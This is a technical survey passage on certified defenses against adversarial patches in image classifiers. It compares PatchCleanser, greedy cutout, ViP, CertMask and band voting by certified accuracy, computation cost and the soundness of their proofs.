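If all the first-round labels agree, an image takes 36 runs. Each mask whose label differs from the majority adds up to 35 more. In the worst case all 36 labels differ and the system tries every pair of masks, which takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs, or almost twice as many if the program reruns a pair when its masks come up in the other order. An attacker who controls most of the first-round labels could try to force this slow case. Certifying a test image also takes 666 runs.

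A variant called challenger masking avoids the slow case. It applies the current candidate mask together with a challenger, a mask that gave a different label. If this joint run gives the challenger's label, the candidate is eliminated. Otherwise, the challenger is eliminated. On a certified image, a mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, because every joint run with it returns y. At most 35 comparisons follow the first round, for a total of 71 runs. Certified accuracy is the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower because a dissenting label needs to pass fewer tests.

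### Accuracy on ImageNet

Against 2% patches, PatchCleanser with a ViT-Base reaches 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is within a point of the undefended network's, and certified accuracy is almost 24 points above Salman and colleagues' band vote. The paper also reports results for a ResNet-50 and for ResMLP, which processes square tokens without attention. The last two columns compare ordinary training with cutout training, which blanks two random 128-pixel squares in each training image.

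| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, cutout training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ViT-Base | 84.8% | 83.9% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.1% | 53.8% |

Cutout training shrinks the transformer's lead over the ResNet from 18 points to 9, the same pattern as in the earlier comparisons. The ResMLP result suggests that attention isn't the only reason for the lead. Without training on masked images, ResMLP certifies 11 points more than the ResNet, although it is less accurate on whole images. Processing the image as square tokens may help by itself, or the published weights may come from a better training recipe.

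Certified accuracy varies widely between classes. It is 100% for hamsters and 4% for the Appenzeller, a dog breed that resembles several others in the dataset. It is also higher for large objects than for small ones, which a mask can hide completely.

The bound is fairly tight. On 1,000 ImageNet images, of which 63.6% had certificates, the strongest attack in the paper reduced accuracy to 69.9% for the defended system and to 0% for the undefended ViT-Base. The defended system's true worst-case accuracy on these images therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9%.

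PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image when processing one image at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti, 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. With only four masks, it took 79 milliseconds and kept 82.7% clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% because the masks had to be much larger.

### Training on the worst pairs of masks

A single wrong answer among the 666 runs prevents certification, so the result depends on the masks most likely to cause an error. Random cutout squares seldom match these masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains the network on them instead.

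Trying all 666 mask combinations for every training image would be too slow. Greedy cutout instead finds the single mask that raises the classifier's error most, keeps it in place, and then looks for the worst second mask. This takes 71 runs and may miss the worst pair. A faster version takes 26 runs by searching with nine large masks and trying small ones only where the large ones raised the error most.

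Greedy cutout raised ViT-Base's certified accuracy against 3% patches from 58.1% to 62.3% without changing the masks or the proof. The new figure is 3.3 points above the original PatchCleanser result of 59.0% for that size.

Training matters far more when one small symbol identifies the class. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers certifies only 1.7% to 4.8% of images in a German traffic sign dataset. A single mask can hide the symbol in the middle of the sign. They trained classifiers on images covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing masks over the center more often. This raised a ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%.

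Accuracy against the optimized patches rose much less, from 74.6% to 85.7%. The normally trained system thus classified most of the attacked images correctly despite having almost no certificates. Its worst-case accuracy is somewhere between about 5% and 75%, and the new training narrows that range to 60%–86%.

### Patches of another size, shape or number

The masks must be large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the patch is. With the 64-pixel masks above, a 33-pixel patch that starts at column 32 extends one pixel past the right edge of the mask that starts at column 0, and one pixel past the left edge of the mask that starts at column 33. No mask hides the patch completely, so the proof fails.

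A defender who is unsure of the patch size can assume a larger patch. Masks made for 64-pixel patches certify 46.1% of ImageNet images, and those certificates also cover every smaller square patch. Masks made for 112-pixel patches certify 20.5%. Clean accuracy stays above 80% even with the 112-pixel masks, so overestimating the patch size mainly reduces the number of images certified.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the patch's size from the image. They start with masks covering a quarter of the image and shrink them until no mask passes the two-round test, which suggests that the masks have become smaller than the patch. They assume that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to mislead the classifier. But an attacker could design a patch that works only when most of it is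 visible. The estimate could then be too small, which would invalidate any certificate based on it.

Patches of other shapes need different masks. Every rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image fits inside one of six shapes, ranging from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, so masks for those six shapes cover every such rectangle. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone.

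To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser treats every pair of masks as one mask and requires the model to classify the image correctly under every combination of up to four masks. It certified 45.8% of the same 500 images against two square patches, each covering 1% of the image. With a set of 36 masks, certifying one image this way would take 66,711 model runs.

### One pretrained transformer for detection and recovery

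*ViP* (2022) uses the same operation for detection and recovery but hides different amounts of the image. For detection, it drops the few tokens a patch could touch and applies PatchVeto's rule. For recovery, it drops all tokens outside a narrow band and applies the 2Δ rule. Its main contribution is the pretraining, but it also adds detection masks that need less computation and a way to detect two patches.

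Both versions start from MAE weights, as PatchCURE does. The detector needs no further training on masked images, but the recovery network trains on single bands for 30 epochs. A system that offers both guarantees therefore needs two sets of weights.

| ViT-Base weights | Clean accuracy | Certified detection, one 32-pixel patch | Certified detection, two 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 81.8% | 67.2% | 12.5% |
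| DeiT | 81.9% | 71.4% | 26.4% |
| MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% | 33.3% |

The original ViT and DeiT have almost the same design and clean accuracy, but DeiT's certified accuracy is 4 points higher against one patch and twice as high against two. The training recipe therefore has a large effect on how well a transformer classifies images with missing tokens. MAE pretraining raises certified accuracy by a few more points.

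The gain is smaller for recovery. With 19-pixel bands, MAE weights raise certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches from 38.3% to 40.3%, and doubling the training to 60 epochs raises it to 41.4%. A larger network helps more. With a stride of 5, ViT-Large reaches 74.1% clean accuracy and 45.4% certified accuracy, the latter about 8 points higher than Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base at the same stride. Like their strided results, the 45.4% is valid only if the program correctly counts the bands at the image edge.

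ViP can also detect a patch by hiding full-height strips of tokens instead of square windows. Against a 32-pixel patch, this takes 12 runs instead of 144, and certified accuracy falls from 74.6% to 70.6%. For patches up to 17 pixels, the time per image drops from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds. The strips also protect against taller patches of the same width.

To detect two patches, ViP treats the 14 × 14 token grid as a ring in each direction, so the starting columns of the two patches are at most 7 apart going the shorter way around, and so are their starting rows. If each patch touches n × n tokens, a window of (n + 7) × (n + 7) tokens can therefore cover both. There are 14 × 14 = 196 such windows, compared with more than 10,000 pairs of small windows.

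For 32-pixel patches, these windows measure 10 × 10 tokens and hide 51% of the grid, which explains the low accuracy in the table. The 33.3% also holds for smaller patches that touch 3 × 3 tokens, including the 1% squares from the PatchCleanser test. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against those squares with the stronger recovery guarantee, but it needs far more runs.

### CertMask: many small masks in a single round

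In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose recovering the label in one round by ensuring that at least k different masks hide the patch, wherever it is.

Consider one direction first. A mask M pixels wide that starts at x hides a p-pixel patch that starts at u exactly when x ≤ u ≤ x + M − p. Each mask therefore handles an interval of patch positions of length M − p, and in two dimensions an area of (M − p)². If every position in an L × L image must fall into at least k such areas, the number of masks N has to satisfy

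$$N\,(M-p)^2\;\ge\;k\,L^2.$$

To come close to this minimum, Lyu and colleagues write k as a product a · b and place the masks (M − p)/a pixels apart horizontally and (M − p)/b vertically, with wrap-around at the edges. This takes

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{aL}{M-p}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{bL}{M-p}\right\rceil$$

masks. For 2% patches they use 48-pixel masks and k = 3 × 2 = 6, which gives 42 × 28 = 1,176.

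CertMask always needs 1,176 runs here, whereas PatchCleanser needs 36 on an image where the first-round predictions agree and at most 666 otherwise. Lyu and colleagues emphasize that CertMask's computation grows with the number of masks n, while PatchCleanser's can grow with n², but CertMask uses many more masks. They publish no running times; at the 16.7 milliseconds per run measured for PatchCleanser, 1,176 runs would take about 20 seconds. Larger masks would reduce the number of runs, to about 50 with 120-pixel masks, but certified accuracy then falls to about 62%.

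With 1,176 masks, CertMask reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy against 2% patches, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The certified figure has a serious problem, because the paper's four theorems are about covering the patch and none of them shows that CertMask's voting rule returns the right label. If the runs disagree and some class has exactly k votes, the rule returns that class, on the reasoning that these votes come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

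An attacker can defeat the rule. Suppose a clean stop sign gets the right label in all 1,176 runs, and a patch changes the label to "speed limit" in six of the runs where the patch is visible. "Speed limit" now has exactly k votes, so CertMask returns it, although the other 1,170 runs still output "stop sign".

Counting the votes differently wouldn't help if the attacker can set every vote the patch touches, because the same 1,170 to 6 split could come from a real speed limit sign on which a patch changed 1,170 runs. PatchCleanser separates the two cases by adding a second mask. On the real speed limit sign, a run whose first mask hides the patch keeps its label wherever the second mask goes. On the stop sign, some second mask hides the patch, and the label changes back to "stop sign".

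The published results also suggest that the rule lets small minorities decide the label too easily. With k = 1, a single wrong run on a clean image can override all the others. In the tests on 3% patches, clean accuracy was 82.0% with k = 1 and 84.5% with k = 6.

The 75.5% is therefore best read as a certified detection figure, justified by the same argument as PatchVeto's. ViP's detector certifies 74.6% against patches of the same size.

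### Certifying the photograph that arrives

The accuracy figures so far count certificates for clean test images. An operator may also want to know whether the label of a particular photograph is safe. PatchCleanser can certify that label if all its two-mask runs on the photograph agree, but a patch that changes the answer in even one run prevents this. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking defenses of this type can't certify any image on which a patch has changed the undefended classifier's label. The system still returns the right label, but without a certificate.

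A band vote can keep its certificate under attack if the lead on the clean image exceeds 4Δ, because no patch can then reduce the lead to the certification threshold of 2Δ. For a 16-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, the clean lead must exceed 136 of the 224 votes. Salman and colleagues' ViT-Base favors the right class by more than 114 votes on 34.3% of images, so somewhat fewer would qualify.

MRCert gets a similar result with masks. If the classifier is correct under every combination of four masks on the clean image, the system can recover and certify the label of any patched version. Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% on ImageNet for 16-pixel patches, where PatchCURE certifies nothing, and say the method avoids the loss of clean accuracy that comes with voting over bands. Checking four masks at a time takes a lot of computation, as it does in the two-patch version of PatchCleanser.

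### Small masks compared with band votes

A 64-pixel mask hides about as much of an image as a 19-pixel band leaves visible. Even with two masks, PatchCleanser leaves at least 84% of the image visible, which explains most of its advantage over band voting in both clean and certified accuracy. PatchCleanser has this advantage even though it requires every run to be right, while band voting tolerates many wrong ones.

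The band vote and PatchCleanser need similar amounts of computation on clean images. With blank tokens dropped, the band vote's 224 runs take about as much computation as 33 ordinary runs of ViT-Base, compared with PatchCleanser's 36 before any second round. But an attacker may be able to slow PatchCleanser down, while the band vote needs the same amount of computation for every image.

The band vote's main advantage is that the defender can compute the votes once and then check them against any patch size. PatchCleanser needs new masks and new runs for each size. A band certificate also covers full-height strips as wide as the patch, which masks sized for square patches do not cover.

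The table lists results for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. The accuracy for greedy cutout is the one Lyu and colleagues report for its faster version. The running times come from different processors and batch sizes, so they are only a rough guide to relative speed.

| Method | Network | Clean | Certified | Runs per image | Guarantee | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, 19-pixel bands | ViT-Base, DeiT weights | 69.3% | 38.3% | 224 short runs | Recovery | 31 ms, A100, large batches |
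| ECViT, 37-pixel bands | ViT-Base | 78.6% | 41.7% | 37 | Recovery | 40 ms, processor not named |
| *ViP*, 19-pixel bands, stride 5 | ViT-Large, MAE weights | 74.1% | 45.4% | 45 short runs | Recovery | Not reported |
| PatchCURE, 14 × 2 groups, k = 12 | ViT-Base, MAE weights | 78.3% | 44.2% | 1 | Recovery | 5 ms, RTX A4000 |
| *PatchCleanser* | ViT-Base | 83.9% | 62.1% | 36 to 666 | Recovery | 672 ms, RTX 2080 Ti, single images |
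| PatchCleanser with greedy cutout | ViT-Base | 82.4% | 64.9% | 36 to 666 | Recovery | Not reported |
| PatchCensor | ViT-Base | 81.8% | 67.2% | 145 | Detection | 240 ms with 169 masks, V100 |
| *ViP*, square windows | ViT-Base, MAE weights | 83.7% | 74.6% | 144 | Detection | 920 ms with 169 masks, processor not named |
| *ViP*, full-height strips | ViT-Base, MAE weights | 83.7% | 70.6% | 12 | Detection | 110 ms for patches up to 17 pixels |
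| CertMask | ViT-Base | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1,176 | Recovery claimed, detection supported | Not reported |

For the detection methods, clean accuracy ignores false alarms, while PatchCleanser returns a label for every image.

Among the methods with a sound recovery proof, PatchCleanser with greedy cutout certifies the most images. PatchCURE certifies about 20 percentage points fewer but needs only one pass through the transformer.
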